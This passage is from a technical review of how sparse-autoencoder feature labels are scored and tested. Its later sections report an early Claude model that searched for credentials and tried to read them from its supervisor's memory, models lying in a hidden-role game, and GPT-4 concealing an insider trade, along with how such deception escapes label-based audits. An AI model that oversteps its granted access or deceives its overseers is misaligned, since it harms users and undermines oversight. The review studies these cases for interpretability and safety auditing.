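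Agreement about which features have good labels was lower. Jin and colleagues scored each feature once from the human predictions and once from the model's, and the correlation between the two scores averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. With 15 passages per feature, one different answer changes a score by almost 7 percentage points, which is a lot when most of the SAEs in the study averaged about 0.92. Random baselines reached 0.87 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), so an average of 0.92 is also less impressive than it sounds.

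Replacing GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5 gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 depending on the type of SAE. But both models come from OpenAI and may make some of the same mistakes.

If a language model's scores closely match people's, it can reasonably replace a person taking the same test, but the test may still be a poor one. Most people would also accept nearly every passage about extended deadlines as being about "time" and reject most random passages, so the label would still score about 0.95.

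The agreement may not extend to more careful labels either. Jin and colleagues asked for labels that were as short and simple as possible, with a limit of 30 words, but Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that their own scorer may have mishandled the experts' more qualified labels. An explainer often has to add conditions to keep a label from being too broad, and a scorer that handles conditions badly will rate the broad version higher even when the negatives are well chosen.

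## Checking that the score measures the label

A label might score 0.85 without accurately describing something the model learned. The scorer might be able to guess the answers without the label, or the feature might reflect patterns in the text that are unrelated to what the model learned. To check for these possibilities, researchers repeat the test without the correct label or without the network's training and see whether the score falls. If a wrong label scores as well as the right one, the score isn't evidence about the label. If features from an untrained network score as well as those from a trained one, a high score isn't evidence that the network learned the concept.

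### A network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on altered versions of them. Some altered versions kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers a model first uses to represent each token.

| Version of the model | What is left of the training |
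|---|---|
| Ordinary trained model | Everything |
| Random weights with the original means and variances | Only the overall scale of the weights |
| The same, but with the original embeddings | The scale and the embeddings |
| The model as it was before training | Nothing |
| Trained model that receives fresh noise in place of each token's embedding | The later weights, but no usable input |

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score them, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained network and its three random versions overlapped. The version that received noise scored near chance, so the test can give low scores when there is nothing to describe. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

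Many features of the random networks fire on a single token. In an untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, the passages that activate one feature most strongly all contain "trainers", including one about a simulator and one about Asics shoes. The feature's label begins "Nouns denoting people who train others", which fits neither of those passages. Another random network has a feature for the token "lat", which appears in the web address of the Los Angeles Times, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov.

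To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If a share `p` of the total activation in the top examples falls on a given token, the entropy is

`H = −sum of p × log2(p)`

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally often on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things, but tended to stay low in the random ones. After training, some features also fired on many different tokens and still scored well, whereas in the random networks, scores generally fell as entropy rose.

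Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found what a trained model has learned, not that SAEs fail to find it. Their experiments cover only one family of models and one corpus, and mainly use one explainer.

### Where the patterns come from

A random network can have features with names because its input already has structure. Suppose that `z` lists which concepts or words are present at a token, with nearly every entry at zero, and that the columns of a matrix `D` give each one a direction. The input to a layer is then `x = Dz`. If the layer multiplies it by a random matrix `W`, the result is

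`Wx = (WD)z`

The list `z` hasn't changed. "Trainers" has a different direction but is present in the same passages, so an SAE can find the new direction much as it would have found the old one. Fresh noise destroys this structure because a word no longer has the same representation each time it appears.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks, the outputs were easier than the inputs to reconstruct from a few features, even when the inputs were plain noise. Random networks may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve it. The experiments don't establish which effect matters more in a full language model.

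Several defenders of SAEs accept the result but blame the scoring. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that a feature for a single token is the easiest kind to label, since the scorer only has to look for that token. Another expects SAE features from random networks to look much worse than those from trained networks on closer inspection. The thread also cites a control experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't find sensible interpretations of these.

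The entropy results support this defence. They also suggest that researchers could better compare trained and random networks by using only features that fire on many different tokens, instead of averaging over all features. Someone who reports only the overall average can't tell whether it comes from abstract concepts or from thousands of features like "trainers".

### Random directions in a trained network

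*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and randomizes part of the SAE instead. The main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each of 200 features per SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 top examples, then used it to classify 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages.

The ordinary SAE scored 0.90. A version whose decoder columns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions scored 0.88 (the paper's abstract gives 0.87). The researchers calculate that the chance that a given true feature direction lies that close to one of the 73,728 random directions is below 1 in 10^315. They conclude that a high label score doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's real features.

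That conclusion holds, but the constrained SAE is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

`0.8 × random direction + 0.6 × learned direction`

where the two parts are perpendicular. Training can choose the second part freely, so the column can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two unrelated directions in this space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training was also free to adjust the encoder, and detection tests only when a feature fires, so it isn't surprising that restricting the decoder hardly changed the score. The result does show that a label can score well beside a partly random decoder direction, which is a problem for anyone who takes the score as evidence of what the feature does to the model.

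A more direct control for firing is to freeze the encoder at random values and train only the thresholds and the decoder. This made the labels much worse, but about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7. In a dictionary of this size, that would be roughly 22,000 features, so a researcher could easily pick out enough plausible labels to fill a paper.

One objection is that SAE features might be meaningful only as groups, so testing them individually would be a mistake. The researchers reply that people label and steer features one at a time, so this defence would undermine the main uses of SAEs. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

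### Scoring without reading the label

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asks whether someone could pass these tests without seeing the label. The main data are fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia has stored for features of GPT-2. Each test has 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't. The scorer reads the label and judges whether the marked tokens fit it.

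The code that builds the tests places the marks as follows:

- If the feature fires on the passage, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's peak.
- If the feature doesn't fire, the code marks `n` randomly chosen tokens. Here `n` is the average number of active tokens in the firing passages, rounded up.

The count `n` includes weakly active tokens, which don't get a mark in the firing passages. The non-firing passages therefore usually have more marks. An invented test for the extended-deadline feature might include these four:

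| Passage | Real activations | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| the court extended the <<deadline>> to Friday | "extended" 2, "the" 1, "deadline" 8 | 1 |
| she asked for an <<extension>> until Monday | "asked" 1, "extension" 7, "until" 2 | 1 |
| <<peel>> the carrots <<and>> slice <<them>> | None | 3 |
| the <<train>> leaves <<at>> half past <<nine>> | None | 3 |

Both firing passages have three active tokens, so `n` is 3, but only one token in each is strong enough to get a mark. Someone who answers "yes" to one mark and "no" to three will get every item right, whatever the label is. In one real test, every firing passage has one mark and every other passage has two, so counting marks gets all 25 answers right.

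Chen compared two versions of this rule with the stored answers of the language-model scorers. One version is told `n` and answers "no" to passages with exactly that many marks. The other has only the marked passages and answers "yes" to any passage with fewer marks than the largest number in the test. The table gives their balanced accuracy:

| Features | Rule told `n` | Rule not told `n` | Language-model scorers |
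|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from GPT-2 | 0.969 | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| Another 500 from GPT-2 | 0.959 | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| 12 from Gemma-2-2B | 0.981 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The rule that uses `n` has an advantage, because the code calculates `n` from the feature's activations. But the rule without `n` also beats the scorers on GPT-2, including on the second 500 features, for which Chen fixed the rule and the analysis in advance. The Gemma sample is too small to show whether the rule without `n` is better there.

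Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the public scoring code. That code reproduces the order of the passages in all 2,030 stored tests, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

Other tests have different giveaways. The current version of Delphi always marks the same position in non-firing passages, and a rule that looks only at that position reaches 0.978. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 passages are mostly 17 tokens long, and activation peaks on the ninth token in 91.3% of those that activate the feature. A simulation that predicts activation only on the middle token gets an average correlation of 0.732. Detection shows passages without marks, so counting marks can't help there.

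### Whether the scorers use the giveaway

A rule that beats a language model shows that the test is flawed, but not that the model exploits the flaw. To check whether it does, Chen gave the non-firing passages sets of marks taken from the firing passages, so that the number and position of the marks no longer revealed the answer. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499. The score from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, fell by only 0.001, so it apparently wasn't counting marks. Llama 3.1 70B also scored the random networks, and its near-chance result on noise also suggests that it wasn't counting marks.

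Gemini 2.0 Flash is a less clear case. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a firing passage when the middle token had no mark. Such passages may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on the same passages fell by only 3.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Google had retired the Gemini model, so Chen couldn't repeat the test with the corrected marks.

Chen then removed the label's information instead, by shuffling the labels in a new test of 49 GPT-2 features. The test used 64-token passages of ordinary web text, with the peak activation at a random position. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 when it read the correct labels and 0.013 when it read shuffled ones. The correct label did better for 46 of the 49 features. Llama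 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with correct labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Predicting activation on the middle token, which had worked well on the stored passages, gave a correlation of only 0.003.

This is good evidence that both models were using the labels, but it isn't evidence that the labels were precise, because a shuffled label is usually about something unrelated. For example, "time" would easily outscore "carrots" on the deadline feature, even though "time" is far too broad.

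The study also doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. In one test, Jev's scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on the new ones, and 0.512 with the scores of the middle-token rule. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, these correlations didn't show that the giveaway had distorted the ranking. But the test might have missed a distortion. When Chen added a position cue for half of the features, the same criterion detected no harm in any of 200 trials. The cue raised the scores but hardly changed their order, so these trials don't show how well the criterion would detect a real reordering.

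The mark cues also didn't explain the one published difference between SAEs that Chen could rescore. Removing them changed the gap between a large and a small SAE on Gemma-2-9B by 0.004, compared with a published gap of 0.03. But the local scorer hadn't reproduced the published gap, so this result only weakly supports the original ranking.

### Scores that barely change when the label is wrong

Even with a fair test and a scorer that reads the label, the formula for the score can hide errors. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 ways of calculating a score. They started with a label that fits a neuron and a list of the inputs that match the label. In one check, they deleted half of the matches at random, as if the label were too narrow. In the other, they added random false matches until the list was twice as long, as if the label were too broad.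 A sound score should fall in both cases.

As the deadline example showed, false alarms barely affect balanced accuracy when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 passages in a million and a label matches exactly those. Doubling the label's matches by adding another 1,000 passages lowers balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, although the feature doesn't fire on half of the passages the label now matches. The middle columns below continue this example. The last column gives results for real neurons from Oikarinen and colleagues, who counted a fall in score only if it exceeded 0.001.

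| Score | Half the matches deleted | Matches doubled | Real neurons whose score fell after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 54% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99.9% |

Like F1, IoU and correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and misses) passed both checks. AUROC failed in the same way as balanced accuracy. The false matches in these checks were random, but real labels are usually too broad in a systematic way, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to dogs. The researchers repeated the check with such broader categories and got essentially the same results.

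Correlation passes only if the inputs are a random sample of the data. Many tests, like the original simulation method, instead use half top-activating inputs and half random ones. With that mixture, the score fell for only 60% of neurons after doubling, because a small random half rarely includes the false matches. The mixture also did worse on neurons whose function the researchers already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. On a measure of how consistently correct labels scored above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation got 0.88 with random samples and 0.66 with the mixture.

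Tests that use new text generated from the label, such as the clarity measure in *FADE*, have the opposite bias and can miss labels that are too narrow.

The better scores take a lot of computation for rare features. If a feature activates on one passage in 10,000, a random sample needs about 500,000 passages to include 50 that activate it.

### Settings that move the score

Researchers often use label scores to decide which SAE design is better. This works only if the design affects the scores more than incidental choices do. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the SAE's design and how much came from the corpus, the random draw of passages, the explainer and the wording of the label.

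The four incidental choices together accounted for more of the variation than the design did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus-8B, the corpus accounted for 50% and the design for 11%. The differences between designs also depended on the score. The largest gap between two designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the same two designs differed by 0.01 on fuzzing.

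Fuzzing was unreliable under every change. When the researchers reworded labels without changing their meaning, lasting differences between features accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores, compared with more than 80% for detection. This is a problem because fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. The figure can also be low when most features have similar scores, which leaves little lasting difference to measure.

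Average scores vary less than the scores of individual features, but they still depend on the corpus. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. The estimates are approximate, and the study used one scorer and one layer of each model.

Stable scores can still be wrong. Chen points out that a giveaway present under every setting adds no variation, so this kind of study can't detect it. For example, a scorer that counted marks might still give consistent scores.

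### What to report beside a score

A score is easier to interpret if the researcher publishes it with the following controls:

| Control | How to run it | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Score each feature with another feature's label on the same passages | The scorer isn't using the label, or the labels are nearly interchangeable |
| Rules without labels | Try to answer from the number of marks, their position and the order of the passages | The level of the score may come from the way the test was built |
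| Random network | Train the same kind of SAE on a model with random weights, and compare features that fire on similar numbers of tokens | The score doesn't show that training produced the feature |
| Random encoder | Freeze the SAE's encoder at random values and repeat the scoring | Chance directions can produce labels that look as good |
| Damaged labels | Delete half of the matches, then double them | The formula can't detect labels that are too narrow or too broad |
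| Repeated draws | Score the same features on several independent samples | The ranking may be luck |

For repeated draws, van der Ben and colleagues suggest two minimum standards. At least half of the variation should come from lasting differences between features, and the top features in different draws should overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. They also ask researchers to report the corpus and its size, the number of passages and how they chose them, the number of draws, and the exact version of the explainer.

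Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if scoring with the real label beats the best rule that ignores labels and scoring with a shuffled label doesn't. Jev failed this demanding standard on Neuronpedia's stored passages, where it scored 0.478 with the real labels, well below the middle-token rule, even though the other experiment showed that it uses labels. In such a case, the remedy is to rebuild the test by cutting passages at random positions and giving firing and non-firing passages the same pattern of marks.

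Shuffling labels requires only another round of scoring, and counting marks takes almost no work, so anyone who publishes label scores can do both. A random-network control requires training a new SAE, so it is more realistic for the group that releases a dictionary than for each person who uses it.

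## Testing a label against what the feature does

A label can correctly describe when a feature fires and still be wrong about its effect, as with the feature that fires on business competition but promotes talk of war. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature, which fires on words such as "cat" and "kitten" and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". Someone who switched it off might find that the model still wrote about cats but used words like "cute" less often.

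To find this kind of error, researchers have to change the feature while the model runs and see what happens to the output. Suppose that feature `j` has activation `f_j` at some token, and that `d_j` is its column of `W_dec`. Setting the activation to a chosen value `m` changes the layer's output from `x` to

`x_new = x + (m − f_j) × d_j`

and the later layers then run as usual. Researchers call this ablation when `m` is zero. Steering uses a higher or lower value, or simply adds a fixed multiple of `d_j` at every token.

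Ablation shows whether the output depends on the feature in a text where it already fires, but changes nothing where the feature's activation `f_j` is zero. Steering can have an effect in any text, but it can also put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons

Huang and colleagues used observation and intervention to test GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Their first test covered 300 labels with high simulation scores. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and wrote a sentence containing each one. The researchers then checked whether the neuron fired on those sentences. They also searched a corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it.

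The labels had an average F1 of 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons, so they contained real information. But among these 300, a higher simulation score wasn't associated with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), so the score didn't help identify the better labels.

The second test used tasks that GPT-2 XL always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation should change the answer:

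1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but substitute the recorded activation.
3. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on about 80,000 neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way, so they also replaced whole groups. On most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Only neurons with labels about numbers had more effect than random ones.

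The failure of single neurons is little evidence against the labels, because even a perfect label would have failed that test. The result for groups is stronger evidence. When the researchers chose neurons whose activation closely tracked the relevant words, rather than choosing by label, the effects were much larger. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words best accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The labels therefore mostly didn't help the researchers find an effect that existed. The comparison is a little unfair to the labels, since the researchers measured the tracking on the test inputs.

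### Labels written from the output

If labels based on firing are poor guides to a feature's effects, an explainer could work from the effects instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of doing this against the usual firing-based method. The first gives the explainer the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses according to the model's weights. The second, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random passages, sets the feature to a high value and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

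One study tested a label by amplifying the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then doing the same with two random features. A judge model was given the label and chose which of the three sets of texts the label described, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The study also checked whether sentences written to fit the label activated the feature more, on average, than neutral sentences.

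For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, labels written from example passages passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels from the weights and 54.9% for labels from TokenChange. The order reversed on the firing test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, labels from passages passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for labels from the weights and 74% for labels from TokenChange. Combining all three sources improved results on both tests in most cases, which suggests that a label can describe both what makes a feature fire and how it affects the output if the explainer has information about both.

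The output test is fairly noisy. The judge only has to tell a feature from two random ones, so a label could pass by naming the right general subject. Labels based on promoted tokens can also miss what a feature does, because some features, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text, have effects that don't correspond to particular words.

### How the two ends of a feature relate

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes for 100 features of Gemma-2-2B. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In another 23%, the promoted tokens expressed a broader version of the concept in the activating passages. In the remaining 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For instance, one feature fired on political events and milestones and promoted words for days, weeks and months.

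Liu and colleagues built an agent that writes three descriptions of each feature, covering what activates it, what it promotes and how the two are connected. The agent can insert any token from the vocabulary into a short template to test whether the feature fires. It can also increase the feature's activation in texts that already activate it and record which next words become more likely. It revises the descriptions until each one passes its own test, for up to ten rounds.

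They then classed the relation between the two ends as Equivalent if both express the same concept, Shift if the concepts differ but have a supported connection, and Break if no connection is apparent. Of 215 Gemma-2-2B features with good descriptions at both ends, 29.3% were Equivalent, 63.7% were Shift and 7.0% were Break. The table gives some of their examples:

| Fires on | Promotes | Class |
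|---|---|---|
| Construction materials | mortar, limestone, blocks | Equivalent |
| Tourism | Malibu, Kauai, Puglia | Shift |
| Legal citations | Code, amended, enacted, statutes | Shift |
| The word "alone" | horrible, disgusting, cruel | Shift |
| "Progress" and related forms | whilst, enquiry | Break |

The large share of features classed as Shift depends on where one sets the boundary between classes. Legal citations and "statutes" seem about as close as construction materials and "mortar", but the two features are in different classes. Someone who steered with the label "legal citations" would get roughly what they expected. The label for the "alone" feature is a better example of one that could mislead. Neuronpedia describes the feature as "Isolation and individualism", but raising it promotes words of disgust.

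The share of Break may be too low, because the agent keeps revising its proposed connection until a judge model accepts it, and with enough attempts it can probably find some connection between most pairs of topics. Two SAE researchers who rated 40 of the proposed connections agreed with the judge in 95% and 92.5% of cases. This agreement supports the judge's reliability, although people also find patterns easily.

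Both studies looked only at features that already had good descriptions at each end, so neither estimates how often a typical label misdescribes a feature's effect. Parkhamchuk and Payne's small check of Delphi's labels comes closer to such an estimate. Liu and colleagues show that describing both ends is useful in practice. When they used their descriptions to choose which features to steer with, results on a standard steering benchmark were 23.2% better than without selection.

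### Scoring a label by its effect

Paulo and colleagues turned the same idea into a score. The model writes text twice from the same prompt, once normally and once with the feature raised. A scorer then reads each text and calculates how probable the label would be as a description of it. The intervention score is the average difference:

`S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | normal text)]`

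For example, if steering raises the probability of the label "words about reputation" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the score is log(20), or about 3.0. A label that fits the steered and unsteered text equally well scores 0, even if it accurately describes the passages that activate the feature.

The score means little unless the researcher controls the strength of the steering. Strong enough steering can make a model repeat one word forever, and a label naming that word would score very well without describing anything the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at the same steering strength, which they define as the average KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they are identical.

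On layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, labels for a trained SAE scored higher on the intervention test than labels for a randomly initialised SAE or labels assigned at random to the trained SAE's features. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features whose firing was hard to describe, such as the one for reputation, were if anything a little easier to describe by their effects. However, each score used labels written for that purpose, so the correlation doesn't show how well an ordinary label would do on the intervention test.

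### Why firing is a poor guide to effects

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain the gap mathematically. They study the scores researchers use to find features related to a behaviour, but labels based on firing have the same weakness. In their simplest example, two quantities are equal in every text, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the output. No amount of ordinary text could reveal this, because the two quantities stay equal unless someone intervenes.

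They prove that the same problem is general. Observing a model on ordinary text reveals its response only to the changes in activation that occur in that text. If an intervention pushes the activation in some other direction, the observations don't determine the size of the effect, or even whether it is positive or negative, without further assumptions.

The model's gradient supplies the missing information. It lists how fast the output would rise if each number in the layer's activation increased slightly, and a computer can calculate it in one backward pass through the network. For a change `Δ` to the activation and an output `F`, the predicted effect is

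`predicted effect = average of (Δ · ∇F)`

Guo and colleagues compared the gradient with a linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activation across many prompts. They used four models and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below chance because it uses only the feature's activation at the last token. It therefore predicts no effect for a feature that fires earlier in the prompt, which was counted as a wrong answer.

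In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A method based on activations had ranked 39 features by their importance for the task. Ablating the first hardly changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though it changed the layer's activation only a quarter as much. Someone who read the label "important for naming languages" beside the 23rd feature would probably expect the right answer to become less likely without it. The researchers chose this example afterwards because it illustrates their point.

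*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* cites similar evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues found that gradient-based estimates predicted the effects of ablation much better than activations did. However, gradients are reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient-based prediction was off by more than half the size of the actual effect for most features.

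### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a clear case of a plausible label that fails to predict a feature's effect. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit a cryptographically signed change to the code. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign the change, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

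A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired intermittently during the episode, most strongly when the model proposed tools for reading that memory, so the label is a good description of when the feature fires. The researchers then had the model continue the same transcript many times, adding a multiple of the feature's direction at every token and varying the multiple between runs.

Lowering the feature reduced the credential search. The model didn't consider looking in the other program's memory and pursued the task by ordinary means. Raising the feature moderately also reduced the search, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at steering strengths well below those that made the output incoherent.

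The label has two natural readings, and neither predicts both results:

| Reading of "unsafe and risky code" | If someone lowers the feature | If someone raises it |
|---|---|---|
| An inclination to write such code | Less credential searching | More credential searching |
| A warning that code is dangerous | More credential searching | Less, with more refusals |
| What happened | Less credential searching | Less, with more refusals |

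Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. A small increase makes the model more likely to represent the action as an option, and a larger one also triggers a refusal. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour, while stronger steering led mostly to refusals. The researchers also compared the feature with emotion directions derived from stories about characters who felt those emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but the similarity was small, with a cosine of 0.13 for the top three.

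The refusals might also have a simpler explanation. The steering affected every token, including the user's request, so the model may have represented the whole task as more dangerous. A model trained to refuse dangerous tasks would then refuse even if the feature did not represent disapproval. Researchers could test this by raising the feature only while the model plans its next step.

I doubt anyone could have predicted these results from a short name. "Risky code, with disapproval" comes closest, but it leaves out how much steering it takes for the disapproval to dominate, which seems to vary between settings. Someone who saw the refusals and renamed the feature "safety warning" might raise it in another setting and get more of the behaviour they wanted to prevent. An accurate description would have to give the effect at several strengths and in several kinds of task. It might also need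 updating, since Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tests how well ordinary labels hold up, using public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Some worked well. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, the model's answer about its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

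A feature in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff". It fired on "coffin", and lowering its activation made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. The intervention helped to correct the label because the feature's firing and its effect both involved those letters. Features in layers 6 and 19 had the same label but fired differently and had different effects when steered.

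Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee. The researchers wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" for one about cafés. If the labels described real differences, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own list, relative to the others. By the study's measure, only two of the five did. Someone who wanted to steer the model towards café culture would have little reason to trust the feature with that label as the best choice.

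Even when a label seemed right, steering sometimes took an odd route:

| Label | Prompt | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions of tennis and related terms" | My favorite sport is | Baseball | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
| "references to the effects of coffee on health" | My favorite drink is | Margarita | Coffee at 5, tea and then coffee at 6 |
| "references to pigeons and airborne topics" | An example for a bird is | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

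These are selected examples, and the researchers make no claim about how common they are. The settings also fixed the random seed, so a table entry could depend on chance in a single sample. The change from baseball to soccer might disappear in an average over a hundred continuations. The robin is harder to attribute to chance, since it appeared at all three strengths. Still, anyone who relies on steering to control a model needs it to work on the first attempt, and these labels didn't indicate that it might fail.

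### Why steering is imperfect evidence

The first difficulty is choosing how strongly to steer, because too little steering has no visible effect and too much breaks the text. The feature for coffee and health began to damage the model's grammar at a strength of 8, while some other features needed 10 or more to have any effect. A researcher who tries only one strength could therefore reject a correct label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reduce this risk by testing each feature at four levels, which they set by how much the steering changes the model's next-word probabilities.

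A successful test can also mislead, because adding enough of a direction can produce a word whether or not the model normally uses the direction that way, as with the edited descriptions that replaced "rabbit" with "mouse". Ablating the feature in texts where it fires naturally gives better evidence of its normal role, but the effects are often small or absent.

An absent effect doesn't prove that a feature is useless. Suppose a model gives the right answer if at least one of two features is active. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, but ablating both would remove the answer. This is likely with SAEs because they often divide a concept among several features. It could also explain why single neurons failed in the tests by Huang and colleagues when larger groups had clear effects. But a test on a group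 can't show which member the label describes.

Testing each feature carefully also takes a lot of compute. The agent that Liu and colleagues built uses about 758,000 tokens per feature, or roughly 12 billion for an SAE with 16,384 features. TokenChange uses only about 5,000 tokens per feature, but its descriptions were much less accurate, averaging 27.8% compared with the agent's 66.7%. A score of 100% means that the description covers all the promoted words and none of the suppressed ones.

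## Relying on labels in a safety audit

A safety audit looks for dangerous habits or aims that ordinary testing may have missed. Nobody can read through 65,000 features during an audit, but anyone can search their labels. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model lied when it told a customer that a product was in stock. The auditor could use labels in several ways:

- **Searching by name.** The auditor finds every feature whose label mentions deception and checks whether any of them fired. If none did, the auditor may conclude that the answer was honest. This is false reassurance if the labels are wrong, or if the model can lie without those features.
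- **Reading a transcript.** The auditor lists the features that fired most strongly and reads their labels. A "deception" feature may have fired only because the customer mentioned a scam, which would be a false alarm. From a list of fifty labels, the auditor can also pick out "sales pressure" and "withholding information", ignore "punctuation in lists", and build a story from the names.
- **Steering.** The auditor lowers the "deception" feature and asks again. A more honest answer seems to confirm the story, but the effect may reverse at another strength, as it did for the "unsafe and risky code" feature. If the answer stays the same, the auditor may wrongly rule out deception.

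### Lies that the deception features missed

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested searching and steering on lies that were easy to recognise. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players with hidden roles try to get their leader elected. Each model received an invented transcript that stopped in the sixth round, when the other players were demanding to know which side the model was on. It was secretly the leader of the Fascists. The rules forbade lying, but a newly elected president could pardon it, and the prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models lied at least once.

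The researchers then searched the labels of an SAE for Gemma 2, using words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Of the features they discuss, only "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably on the lies. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire in most examples. The news feature had no obvious reason to fire during a party game, but an auditor could reasonably have expected the political speech feature to fire, because a candidate's false speech before a vote closely fits its label.

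The same features were mostly inactive on published examples in which GPT-4 concealed an insider trade. Gemma was only reading these examples, so they test whether the features activate on another model's deception, not on Gemma's own.

The team steered Llama 3.3 70B using an SAE from Goodfire, adjusting more than 100 features by hand. They used a version of the game that was about snails and slugs, to avoid politics. Turning a deception feature down as far as possible never stopped the model from lying about its side, even when the feature was labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the controls worked for at least some topics.

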